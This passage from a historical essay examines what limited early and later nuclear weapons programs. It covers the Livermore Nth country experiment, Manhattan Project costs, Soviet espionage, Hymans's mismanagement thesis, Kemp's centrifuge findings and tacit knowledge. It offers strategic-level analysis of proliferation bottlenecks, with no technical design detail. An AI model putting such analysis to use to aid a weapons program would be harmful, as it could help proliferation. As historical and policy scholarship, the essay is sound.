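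The redactions also make it hard to tell whether the physicists followed the same route as Los Alamos or found another. Wellerstein told Gizmodo in 2025 that he would rather know their route than their final design. He wondered whether they had thought about the problem differently from the Los Alamos designers, and how far working from open sources pushes people toward one route. If published accounts led them along the Los Alamos route, the experiment measured how much of that route had become public. If they found another, it would suggest that good physicists can work out a bomb in more than one way, and that keeping any one route secret protects less than officials might hope.

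### A design, a working bomb and a national program

People have drawn at least three different claims from the experiment, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The best-supported claim is that a few very good physicists with no weapons experience can draw up a detailed design for a fission bomb from the open literature. Livermore tested this directly, and its physicists succeeded, but they had a great deal of expert help with their calculations and experiments, which qualifies the claim. Even Wellerstein, the most prominent skeptic, seemed by 2025 to accept that this kind of secrecy would not stop a country with only three physicists from designing a weapon. There is also slight evidence that the Livermore physicists had learned to interpret the world's bomb programs correctly. In December 1966 they wrote that China might test a thermonuclear weapon within about a year if the news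 reports about its tests were accurate, and China did so the following June.

The bomb would probably have worked, but outsiders have to rely on Livermore's judgment, which they cannot reconcile with the critique while the official conclusions stay secret. That judgment also covers only the bomb as drawn, with every part perfect, because rule 6 allowed nothing else. An Nth country would not have Livermore to check its design. Its leaders would have only their own designers' confidence, and the reviewers thought the experiment's designers were too confident, so the leaders would have a strong reason to test the bomb before relying on it.

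The experiment provides almost no evidence for the third claim, that a small country could build the bomb. The limiting factor may well be access to fissile material rather than scientific know-how, but the physicists could not have shown this, although Nautilus writes that they did. Rule 6 gave them the material, so the experiment could not test whether it was harder to get than the know-how.

Livermore studied production only on paper. For the 1967 report, C. R. Henry estimated what it would take to make five to ten of the physicists' weapons a year. The weapon factory would need about ten buildings and a staff of about 400, compared with the three people who had designed the bomb. He estimated that a typical reactor and its processing plants would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred more workers. These estimates were low because Henry assumed that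 the country would buy whatever it could on the world market and already had a munitions plant that could house the factory. The CIA's 1963 estimate had allowed almost as much for the materials and plutonium of a program making only one or two weapons a year.

Henry expected plutonium production to limit how fast the country could make weapons, so the weapon factory would usually need to run only one shift a day. He estimated how long the country would take to make its first and later weapons once it had the factory, but not how long it would take to build the factory.

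## What set the pace of the first five bomb programs?

By the time Livermore's physicists finished the experiment, five countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Each had to obtain the fissile material that the experiment's rules assumed was already available. If design held a program back, its plutonium or enriched uranium should have been ready before the design was, and if material held it back, the design should have been ready first.

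The table gives the dates for each program. A question mark means that the date is approximate or that a historian could reasonably choose another.

| Program and type of bomb | Usable design | Enough fissile material | First explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, uranium gun | February 1945 | July 1945 (?) | 6 August 1945 (Hiroshima, with no earlier test) |
| United States, plutonium implosion | March 1945 | May to July 1945 (?) | 16 July 1945 |
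| Soviet Union, plutonium implosion | American design from a spy, 1945; Soviet version of it by 1949 (?) | Mid-1949 (?) | 29 August 1949 |
| Britain, plutonium implosion | Outline in 1947 (?), final version in 1952 (?) | Summer 1952 (?) | 3 October 1952 |
| France, plutonium implosion | 1959 (?) | 1959 (?) | 13 February 1960 |
| China, uranium implosion | 1963 (?) | First half of 1964 (?) | 16 October 1964 |

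Most of the design dates are uncertain because designers keep changing a bomb's design until shortly before they explode it. The French dates are too rough to show whether the design or the plutonium was ready last.

In every program, the first explosion came within about a year of the fissile material becoming available, and no country seems to have had a large stock of it waiting for a design. This suggests that material set the pace, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A director who knows that his plutonium is three years away can let the designers take three years, so the design and the material will tend to be ready together even if the designers could have finished much sooner.

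### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The United States spent almost $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project through 1945. The breakdown below comes from *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study of the cost of American nuclear weapons, edited by Stephen Schwartz, as reproduced in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. All amounts are in the dollars of the time.

| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
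|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw and special materials for all sites | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design and assembly) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

For every dollar that went to Los Alamos, about $21 went to Oak Ridge and Hanford. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, adds that nearly three-quarters of the total paid for plant, presumably meaning construction and other one-time costs. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made a similar point to Congress in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be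 no atomic bomb".

The 4 percent figure understates the share of spending that design would take in a later country's program. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making fissile material would work, so the Americans built plants for several at once. The two largest enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, which used different processes, cost $512 million and $478 million. A later country could pick one route. If the United States had built only Hanford and Los Alamos, and each had cost what it actually did, Los Alamos would have taken 16 percent of the total. That is close to the CIA's 1963 estimate for a minimal plutonium program, in which developing and fabricating the weapon took a little over a fifth of the money. Design costs about the same however many plants a country builds, so it takes a larger share of a smaller program.

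The budget doesn't show which step delayed the others. The laboratory cost less than the plutonium plants, but it still wasn't ready in the summer of 1944, when the first of those plants were nearly finished.

### The summer of 1944

Los Alamos planned a plutonium gun called Thin Man, but measurements on plutonium from an experimental reactor showed that it contained an isotope that would start the chain reaction too early and ruin the bomb. F. G. Gosling's official history of the Manhattan Project, in a chapter called *Elimination of Thin Man*, dates the decision to stop work on the plutonium gun to 17 July 1944. That left the United States without a bomb that could use the plutonium it was about to produce at Hanford. The first Hanford reactor and the first plant for extracting its plutonium were almost complete by then, according to Gosling's chapter on *Hanford's Role*.

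Implosion was the only way to use Hanford's plutonium, and Los Alamos did not yet know how to make it work. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory that month. As Gosling recounts in *Reorganizing for the Final Push*, he put Robert Bacher in charge of implosion experiments and bomb design and George Kistiakowsky in charge of the explosives. The laboratory was short of people, especially physicists, and its secretive purchasing system kept delaying supplies. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*, James Conant, a senior scientific administrator on the project, sent Los Alamos as many scientists as the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories could spare and hired every civilian machinist he could find. The Army added enlisted men, and an experienced industrial engineer helped the academics move from research to production.

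The project's leaders approved an implosion design in March 1945, eight months after giving up the plutonium gun. Plutonium began to arrive in quantity in May, and the test followed on 16 July, twelve days later than planned. Design work continued after the approval, and Los Alamos was still testing the explosive assembly in the last days before the test. General Groves had hoped to have implosion weapons in the first half of the year.

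The failure of the plutonium gun probably delayed the bomb by a couple of months at most, though the delay is hard to estimate. A working gun would have spared Los Alamos the hardest part of its job, but the gun method is less efficient, so each bomb would have needed more plutonium and might not have been ready any sooner. Still, for most of the year after July 1944, design was the step most likely to hold up the plutonium bomb. Design work caught up with the plutonium supply because the government could move some of the best physicists in the world to one laboratory.

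Los Alamos froze the gun design for the uranium bomb in February 1945 and was confident enough in it to skip a test. It then waited until July for Oak Ridge to enrich enough uranium.

### How the Soviet Union got its material

In 1939 and 1940 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published papers on the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction, and by 1941 they had worked out that an explosive one was possible with a modest amount of the right material. The German invasion that June stopped the work. In October a Soviet spy sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Nothing came of it, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow and partly because Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

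The Stanford historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet project, led by the physicist Igor Kurchatov from 1943, still had no more than about a thousand people in early 1945. It grew after the bombing of Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin set up a committee under Beria with power over any ministry whose help it needed. According to official figures he cites, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way in 1951. At least 300,000 of them mined or prospected for uranium, mainly in the Soviet Union and East Germany, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. The weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium center together accounted for about 100,000.

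Uranium had so few uses before the war that hardly anyone had looked for it. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), based on Russian publications of the 1990s, reports that the Soviet uranium mines had 565 workers in April 1945, and that donkeys and sometimes camels carried ore out of the Pamir Mountains. The historian of science Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the United States, meanwhile, had secretly secured control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where their uranium would come from.

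The Soviets got their first large supply of uranium from the defeated Germans. The physicists Khariton and Isaak Kikoin went to Germany in May 1945 and found a hidden stock of uranium compounds, which Khariton shipped home. Kurchatov estimated that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and mines there and elsewhere in Eastern Europe supplied most of the early program's uranium. Prisoners also dug ore in Central Asia. Very few of them were freed, according to a passage from Holloway's book quoted in The New York Review of Books.

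The reactors also needed extremely pure graphite and uranium metal. The Moscow factory that made the graphite had to adopt a new process and replace all its equipment, according to Shamberg. About 200 German specialists came to the Soviet Union to work on uranium, though not on the bomb itself. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, received the country's highest civilian honor for his work on uranium metal. Kurchatov started the experimental reactor on 25 December 1946.

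The next reactor, which was to make plutonium for bombs, had problems from the start. It was working satisfactorily only in the fall of 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum's history of the Soviet project. Holloway recalled in his interview that the Soviets had to shut it down for a year. The shutdown was probably shorter, since a year is hard to fit in before they exploded a plutonium bomb in August 1949. The enrichment plant did worse and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway said that if it had worked earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb.

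Kurchatov originally promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project could not meet that date. The first Soviet test came about two years later than promised, though it was still early enough to shock Washington.

In September 1945 Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years to acquire the scientific knowledge, given good management and German help, and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems. If work on science and industry ran side by side, these figures implied about five years for an all-out program, and the Soviets took four. Groves expected seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace, and by November he was telling the Senate that a fully secret program would take 15 to 20. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the main obstacles, which were the shortage of uranium, weak heavy industry and the needs of the civilian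 economy, but underestimated how brutally Stalin could override them.

### What espionage saved

The Soviets had the American design long before they had the plutonium to build it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in July and dropped on Nagasaki in August. Khariton, who became the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly. They also had reason to prefer a proven design because their scientists feared prison or worse if the first test failed.

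The Soviets also learned from Fuchs about the problem that had ruled out the plutonium gun. According to Holloway, this was entirely new to Soviet physicists, who had no samples of plutonium to measure. They could therefore go straight to implosion for their plutonium bomb, whereas the Americans had discovered the problem only when the first Hanford reactor was almost complete.

Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviets would have had their first bomb without espionage, which would mean that the spies saved them about two to three years. This appears at first to conflict with the view that material set the pace, because if the Soviets spent four years waiting for plutonium, a stolen design should have saved them no time.

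Part of the answer is that the spies supplied more than a bomb design. In a wartime letter that Carnegie Quarterly quotes, Kurchatov wrote that espionage had allowed his researchers to "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem and to learn of new technical methods. He was then leading a general research program, much of it directed at building a reactor, and information of that kind shortens the wait for fissile material.

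The other part may be that Soviet designers working alone would have taken longer than four years. They tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951, two years after the copy. If they could not have done it sooner, design would have become the bottleneck without Fuchs, and his description saved up to two years. But the copy had priority until 1949, and without it Khariton could have put everyone on the Soviet design. Two years is therefore an upper limit, and the real saving on design could have been much smaller. The estimate of 1951 or 1952 doesn't separate time saved on design from time saved on reactors, and it may be impossible to do so.

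### Britain, France and China

Britain had an unusual advantage in design. William Penney, who led its weapons work, and several of his colleagues had been at Los Alamos, so they already knew the American bomb at first hand when ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British one. An American law of 1946 had cut off further help. The British could still use what they remembered, but they had to develop the skills to build a bomb at home.

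The British had no plutonium industry. Engineers began building two reactors at Windscale, in northwest England, in 1947. The first started in October 1950, and the plant that extracted the plutonium began work early in 1952. Penney's team received its first Windscale plutonium that spring and also needed some Canadian plutonium to be ready for the test in October. The plutonium supply almost certainly set the date of the test, since the material arrived only months before it and more than five years after the decision to build a bomb.

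France's pace depended heavily on its governments. Its atomic energy program began before any government had committed itself to a bomb. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France allowed secret preparatory work on a weapon at the end of 1954, and French engineers started up their first plutonium-producing reactor, at Marcoule, in 1956. But Prime Minister Félix Gaillard didn't give the order to prepare a test for early 1960 until April 1958, the year the plant for extracting plutonium opened. By then the designers had been at work for over three years. Because the reactors were running before the formal order, a faster French program would mainly have needed an earlier decision.

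In January 1955, Chinese leaders decided to build a bomb, counting on Soviet help. Moscow agreed in 1957 to supply a sample bomb, refused in 1959 to deliver it, and withdrew its experts in 1960. Chinese physicists then worked out the theoretical design largely by themselves, and Chinese accounts date it to 1963. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the Soviets had helped to start, produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, and China tested its first bomb nine months later.

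In 1963, American analysts tried to predict the date of the first Chinese bomb test from photographs of a reactor, which would produce plutonium, but the bomb used uranium. Their estimate of late 1964 or later, assuming normal difficulties, was still correct. The Chinese physicists finished their design only about a year before there was enough uranium, so design would have delayed the test if it had taken two years longer.

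### Three person-years against a plutonium industry

The weapon factory in C. R. Henry's cost appendix to Frank's report had a staff of about 400. They would match the physicists' three person-years of work in about two working days. The plutonium plants needed several hundred more people.

Henry based his estimate of $60 million for the reactor and its processing plants on published prices for power reactors and a 1964 document on plutonium production at the Savannah River Plant, an American weapons site. The document put a small plutonium reactor at $30 million to $45 million and one ten times as powerful at $95 million to $135 million. Ten times the output therefore cost only about three times as much, so a small country would pay the most for each bomb's worth of plutonium. Henry noted that a country might also want its reactor for electricity, so the bomb program need not bear the whole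 cost.

Another Livermore specialist, R. A. James, wrote that a team of chemical engineers "would have no trouble" designing and running a plant for one of the weapon's special materials, and that the design and construction would take 10 to 20 engineers. The early Soviet plants had more difficulty. Holloway (2004) notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by the Russian historian A. K. Kruglov, that Kruglov describes start-up problems at both the plutonium reactor and the enrichment plant, and damage to workers' health from the rush.

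Design is far more likely to delay a program than the comparison of two working days with a whole industry suggests. That comparison is fair for labor, but delay depends on calendar time. The experiment took two years and seven months from its start to the full report. The Soviets waited nearly four years for their plutonium after Stalin's order, the British more than five after their decision, and the Chinese nine for enriched uranium, so the material took between one and a half and three and a half times as long as the design.

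A team that began in Moscow in August 1945 and worked at the same pace as Livermore's would have finished its design in March 1948, a little over a year before the plutonium was ready. That is a thin margin, because the Moscow team would have had no electronic computer and none of the twenty years of published science that Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden could read, and it would still have had to turn its drawings into parts.

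## Why did later bomb programs stall or fail?

Each of the first five countries to get the bomb exploded one within ten years of deciding to build it. Many experts expected later countries to find it easier, since much of the physics had been published and suppliers were selling reactors. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1976 that in ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American atomic program, estimated that any well-industrialized and determined society would need less than three years to build one.

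Most later programs took far longer, and many never produced a bomb. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), political scientist Jacques Hymans quotes these predictions and tries to explain why they were wrong.

### How Hymans counts

Hymans started from a list by fellow political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way of countries that had pursued nuclear weapons rather than merely explored the idea. He dates each project from the year the leaders decided to pursue a bomb. A project succeeds with the first working test explosion, or in rare cases when the country puts untested weapons into service, and it fails when the country gives up. He counts 17 projects up to 2010. The table shows how many years each lasted.

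| Outcome | Started before 1970 | Started in 1970 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Got a bomb | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, Israel 15, India 10 | Pakistan 18, South Africa 5, North Korea 29 |
| Gave up | None | Libya 33, South Korea 8, Yugoslavia 13, Brazil 12, Iraq 9, Syria 6 |
| Unresolved | None | Iran 26 |

All seven early projects succeeded, but only three of the ten later ones did. According to Hymans, the early successes took an average of about seven years and the later ones about 17.

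The fall in the success rate is hard to attribute to chance. Excluding Iran, six of the 16 projects failed, and all six were among the nine later ones. If failures were spread at random, that would happen only about once in 95 tries. The durations are much weaker evidence. The 17-year figure is the mean of 5, 18 and 29 years, and without North Korea it would be eleven and a half. The durations also depend on which dates are used. Israel's 15 years become nine if its first operational weapon dates from 1967, as Avner Cohen believes.

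Hymans calls all such lists "quite unreliable", since governments hide their nuclear work and scholars disagree about definitions, though he says other lists show the same trends. The distinction between pursuing and exploring is the most doubtful part. He added Yugoslavia because its president, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974, and he suspects that Singh and Way had classed it as exploration only because nothing came of it. If they also classed early failures as exploration, that partly explains the perfect record before 1970. He also removed Argentina, which he thinks never had a weapons project, and added Syria, whose suspected reactor became known in 2007. These changes did not create the pattern, since four of the seven later projects with a known outcome would still have failed without Yugoslavia and Syria.

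A bigger difficulty is that the programs counted as having been given up ended for very different reasons. South Korea stopped under American pressure, and Israel bombed the Syrian reactor. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing the book in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), suggests that Brazil had less need of a bomb as its security improved. When a government loses interest or an ally persuades it to stop, that doesn't show it couldn't have built a bomb.

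### Rulers and their scientists

Hymans blames bad management. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists, engineers and technicians to do meticulous work for years. In his view, a well-run project gives its people ample resources, lets them control their own work, and wins their commitment, usually through national pride.

Whether rulers leave technical decisions to professionals depends largely on the kind of state. Hymans, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, calls a state "legal-rational" if rules and a professional civil service make it hard for leaders to meddle in those decisions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, power is personal and officials expect the ruler to interfere. The more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more he interferes and the worse the project runs.

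Hymans also questions the usual explanations in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay based partly on the book. Lack of money does not explain the failures, because the countries that failed were on average considerably richer when they started than the countries that succeeded. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire the bomb, took effect in 1970, but its inspections and export controls were feeble until the early 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. Lack of experience does not explain the failures either. The book points out that most of the later countries had run at least a research reactor for years before they tried for a weapon, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were working in a new field.

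Hymans's main example of mismanagement is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear program in 1987. According to *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book, Kamel abruptly dropped the program's existing enrichment method in favor of gas centrifuges, machines that separate uranium isotopes by spinning at very high speed. According to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

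China's program succeeded even though Mao Zedong was at least as capricious as Saddam. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran it, protected his scientists from political interference and put expertise ahead of loyalty, and China had a bomb three years before its target date. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished before Mao began the Cultural Revolution in 1966, when the country's leading nuclear scientists would have been sent to work on farms.

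Fuhrmann objected that several cases fit the part of Hymans's theory about scientists but not the part about states. The Soviet Union was a neopatrimonial state when it built the second-fastest bomb, and China was one too. The United States was the fastest of all, yet it scores lower than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Hymans answered in the same roundtable that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people can overcome, and that Mao's party contained a rival faction that wanted orderly administration. He may well be right about China, but the theory is hard to refute if a gifted general or a hidden faction can explain every country that does better than expected. Hymans also concedes that his numerical index is very crude.

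Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, disputed Hymans's account of Iraq. By his reading of Hymans's evidence, Saddam left the scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. A scientist, project head Jafar Dhia Jafar, isolated teams from one another and insisted on a poor technical choice. Kampani thinks Iraq was short of skilled people and industry. He also asks why the same regime managed to produce ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

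Both critics could also have pointed out that the countries best able to build a bomb mostly stopped trying. In 1963, American analysts put Canada, Sweden, West Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries that could have a device within six years of deciding to build one. None of the five appears on Hymans's list, and all of them joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The countries that tried later mostly had weaker industry, weaker institutions and stronger enemies. Some of the slowdown must reflect which countries were still trying, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be for Japan to build a bomb.

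### Libya had the blueprints

Libya comes closest to a real test of how much a weapon design helps a country that has little else. Its supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani who had learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands for the European enrichment company URENCO. Khan took that knowledge home, became a leading figure in Pakistan's program, and later ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant from him, and it also received blueprints for a nuclear explosive device.

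Libya made almost no headway toward a bomb. After Muammar Qaddafi abandoned the project in 2003, international inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. An American presidential commission on intelligence warned in 2005 that a state may be able to buy parts without being able to "put them together and make them work".

A free design saved Libya no time because Libya never had any uranium to put in a bomb, which is what the bottleneck model predicts for a country that starts from nothing. Without that uranium, Libyan engineers never got as far as trying to build the device from the drawings, so the case doesn't show whether they could have. Hymans's figure of 33 years also exaggerates the length of the attempt, since Libya made its big purchases from Khan late in that period. Qaddafi gave up partly because he wanted to end his country's isolation.

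The bomb blueprints that Libya obtained were, by most accounts, for a Chinese design that China had earlier shared with Pakistan. If so, the design had already helped Pakistan build a weapon before it reached Libya, which could not use it.

### Iraq, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea

Iraq lacked highly enriched uranium. After nearly ten years and about a billion dollars, it had made tiny quantities of slightly enriched uranium and none of weapons grade. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government also started a crash program to make one bomb from reactor fuel it had legally bought abroad, but by Hymans's account this stalled too before the Gulf War ended. The inspectors who arrived in 1991 found large, well-equipped secret plants, and many observers concluded that Iraq had been months away from a bomb. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Målfrid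 Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of both programs, describes regimes that looked efficient from outside but were often chaotic. Rulers like Saddam and Qaddafi weaken formal institutions to keep power in their own hands, which helps them stay in office but leaves the state with few means of setting up and managing a complicated technical program. Her explanation accounts for the slow years before Kamel better than Hymans's does, because a weak state can neglect its scientists as well as bully them.

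Pakistan had help that Libya lacked. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) reports that between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan a weapon design, significant quantities of highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Pakistan is thought to have assembled its first weapon in 1990, 18 years after it started, and it tested in 1998. The 1990 date is uncertain, and Pakistan had reason to stop short of a finished bomb because it depended on American aid. Kroenig reports the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing an implosion weapon without the Chinese design. This is one of the few cases where a lack of design knowledge might have caused a serious delay, but China provided so much other help that nobody can say how long the delay would have been.

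South Africa's program took only five years by Hymans's count, which starts in 1974, and it seems to have lacked little. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) traces its success to the training of its scientists. In the 1950s South Africa had people who understood nuclear theory but had never built or run anything, so it sent them to American and European laboratories, mostly for peaceful work. Five of its laboratory heads trained at the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. The scientists came home and built an enrichment industry and then a small number of gun-type bombs, which the government dismantled in the early 1990s. Much of the preparation therefore came before 1974, and the five years cover only the last part of a much longer effort. Carrigan finds the same pattern of study abroad and work at home in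 almost every successful program. These programs almost never recruited foreigners for important work, though Chinese technicians in Pakistan and the Germans who made uranium metal for Stalin are exceptions.

North Korea had plutonium before it had a working bomb. American intelligence agencies estimated how much it had, assumed that making a weapon was the easy part, and concluded that the country had one or two bombs by the 1990s. Its first test, in October 2006, largely fizzled. Hymans takes this as proof that the earlier bombs didn't work, and he dates North Korea's first minimally successful test to 2009. Outsiders can't tell whether the fault lay in the design, the parts or the assembly, but analysts had assumed that all of these were easy. The 2006 test also supports the Livermore reviewers who thought designers should not be too sure of a yield before a test. North Korea overcame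 the failure within about a decade. It tested four more times after 2009, and its 2017 explosion was far more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

### Iran before and after the strikes

By Hymans's count, Iran had been at work for 26 years and had only just begun to accumulate uranium enriched to 20 percent, well short of weapons grade. In the 1990s most American and Israeli official estimates were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. Khan's network sold Iran enrichment technology, and Carrigan says that by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at reactor sites. Yet in the early years Iran lost a significant number of centrifuges because technicians made a small mistake in handling the parts, and its engineers needed time to find the cause.

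Iran eventually got much better at enrichment. From 2021 it produced uranium enriched to 60 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran had looked like one of Hymans's failures in 2012, but by 2021 it had nearly solved its material problem, and what it lacked was arguably an order from its leaders to build a weapon.

In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Israel also killed a number of leading nuclear scientists, whose experience would take years to replace. The bombing wrecked much of the equipment, but in the following months international inspectors could not establish what had happened to the enriched uranium. If most of it survived, killing the people who would have turned it into a weapon may have delayed the first bomb more than destroying centrifuges did. Iran was at war again in 2026, which makes the effect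 of the first attacks even harder to isolate.

Hymans had warned in 2012 and 2013 against attacking Iran. He thought that Iran's best scientists were probably reluctant to build a bomb for their government, and that an attack would rally them behind it. His precedent was Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. Hymans argues that Saddam had only vague intentions at that point, and that the raid pushed him into a dedicated weapons project staffed by angry and enthusiastic scientists. But that project produced no bomb in the following decade, so it is better evidence that bombing can provoke a government to start a weapons project than that it brings a bomb sooner. Iran in 2025 also had far more trained people and far better centrifuges than Iraq had in 1981.

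### Can any country now make its own material?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks the technical barrier has largely gone. In Kemp (2014), *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he argues that nearly any state could make the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled goods, because ordinary engineering has improved while the machine has stayed the same. His team studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, he told MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which he thinks many or most developing countries could now match.

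Several of the countries Kemp studied, such as Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. He concludes that what a government wants matters more than what technology it can get, and that policy should address the fears and desire for status that make governments want the weapon.

Kemp's evidence and Hymans's are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Kemp still sees one hard part, knowing how to run a research and development program. He says that political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya, and possibly Iraq. He considers such countries a small subset of likely proliferators, while Hymans thinks most of the developing world has the same weakness. The two men also studied different groups of countries. Many of Kemp's centrifuge builders were well-run countries that didn't want a bomb, so Hymans didn't count them, and they show what a competent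 state can do with a modest team. Iran's history matters most for whether a badly run state could do as well, and it seems to show that one could, though very slowly and with purchased help at first.

If Kemp is right, design knowledge becomes more important, because cheap centrifuges shorten the wait for material.

### What outside help has to include

Kroenig, a political scientist, argues that help from another state with sensitive nuclear technology lets a country skip design stages, learn from people with experience, save money, and finish before other countries can apply pressure. Of the nine countries that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, he counts three, Israel, China and Pakistan, as having received such help. In his statistical analysis, which allows for other possible causes, recipients were more likely to get the bomb, as were countries above a certain level of industrial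 development. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help in the 1960s, and after both refused it never got beyond a rudimentary civilian program.

Six of the nine therefore built nuclear weapons without such assistance, although his category is narrow. He counts the Soviet Union as unaided despite Klaus Fuchs's spying, and Britain as unaided despite its scientists' years at Los Alamos. Suppliers may also have chosen to help countries that were likely to succeed anyway.

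Hymans accepts that foreign help can speed up a well-managed project, but thinks a badly managed one gains much less and may even be harmed by it. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to Western laboratories from the early 1950s, and thousands of scientists and engineers eventually emigrated, so when Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, too few people were left to build it. Rulers who seek help abroad may also be unable to tell an expert from a fraud. Juan Perón of Argentina gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter a secret island laboratory, and in 1951 wrongly announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion.

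The recipients got different things, as the table shows. It combines Kroenig's account of China, Israel and Pakistan with Hymans's account of Libya.

| Recipient | Weapon design from abroad | Help with fissile material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None | Soviet parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, and training | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | From France | A French-built reactor and reprocessing plant, and training | Had a weapon by 1967 |
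| Pakistan | From China | Chinese enriched uranium, enrichment technology and technicians | Had a weapon by about 1990 |
| Libya | From Khan's network | A centrifuge kit, much of it never unpacked | Gave up in 2003 |

Besides the equipment, the three countries that succeeded all had foreigners who trained their people or got their plants running. China succeeded without a foreign design.

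## Does written knowledge suffice, or must skills be learned in person?

The foreign specialists who helped China, Israel and Pakistan presumably brought knowledge that drawings don't contain. Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, called this tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century and observed that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, Polanyi's interest was partly political. He feared that governments would take over science, and thought they could never fully do so if much of what scientists knew was too personal for a state to possess.

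Dennis gives examples from ordinary science. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. This dependence can fade. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory needed an especially skilled technician to get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

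### An argument that the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. Their article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenged the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. MacKenzie reprinted it almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

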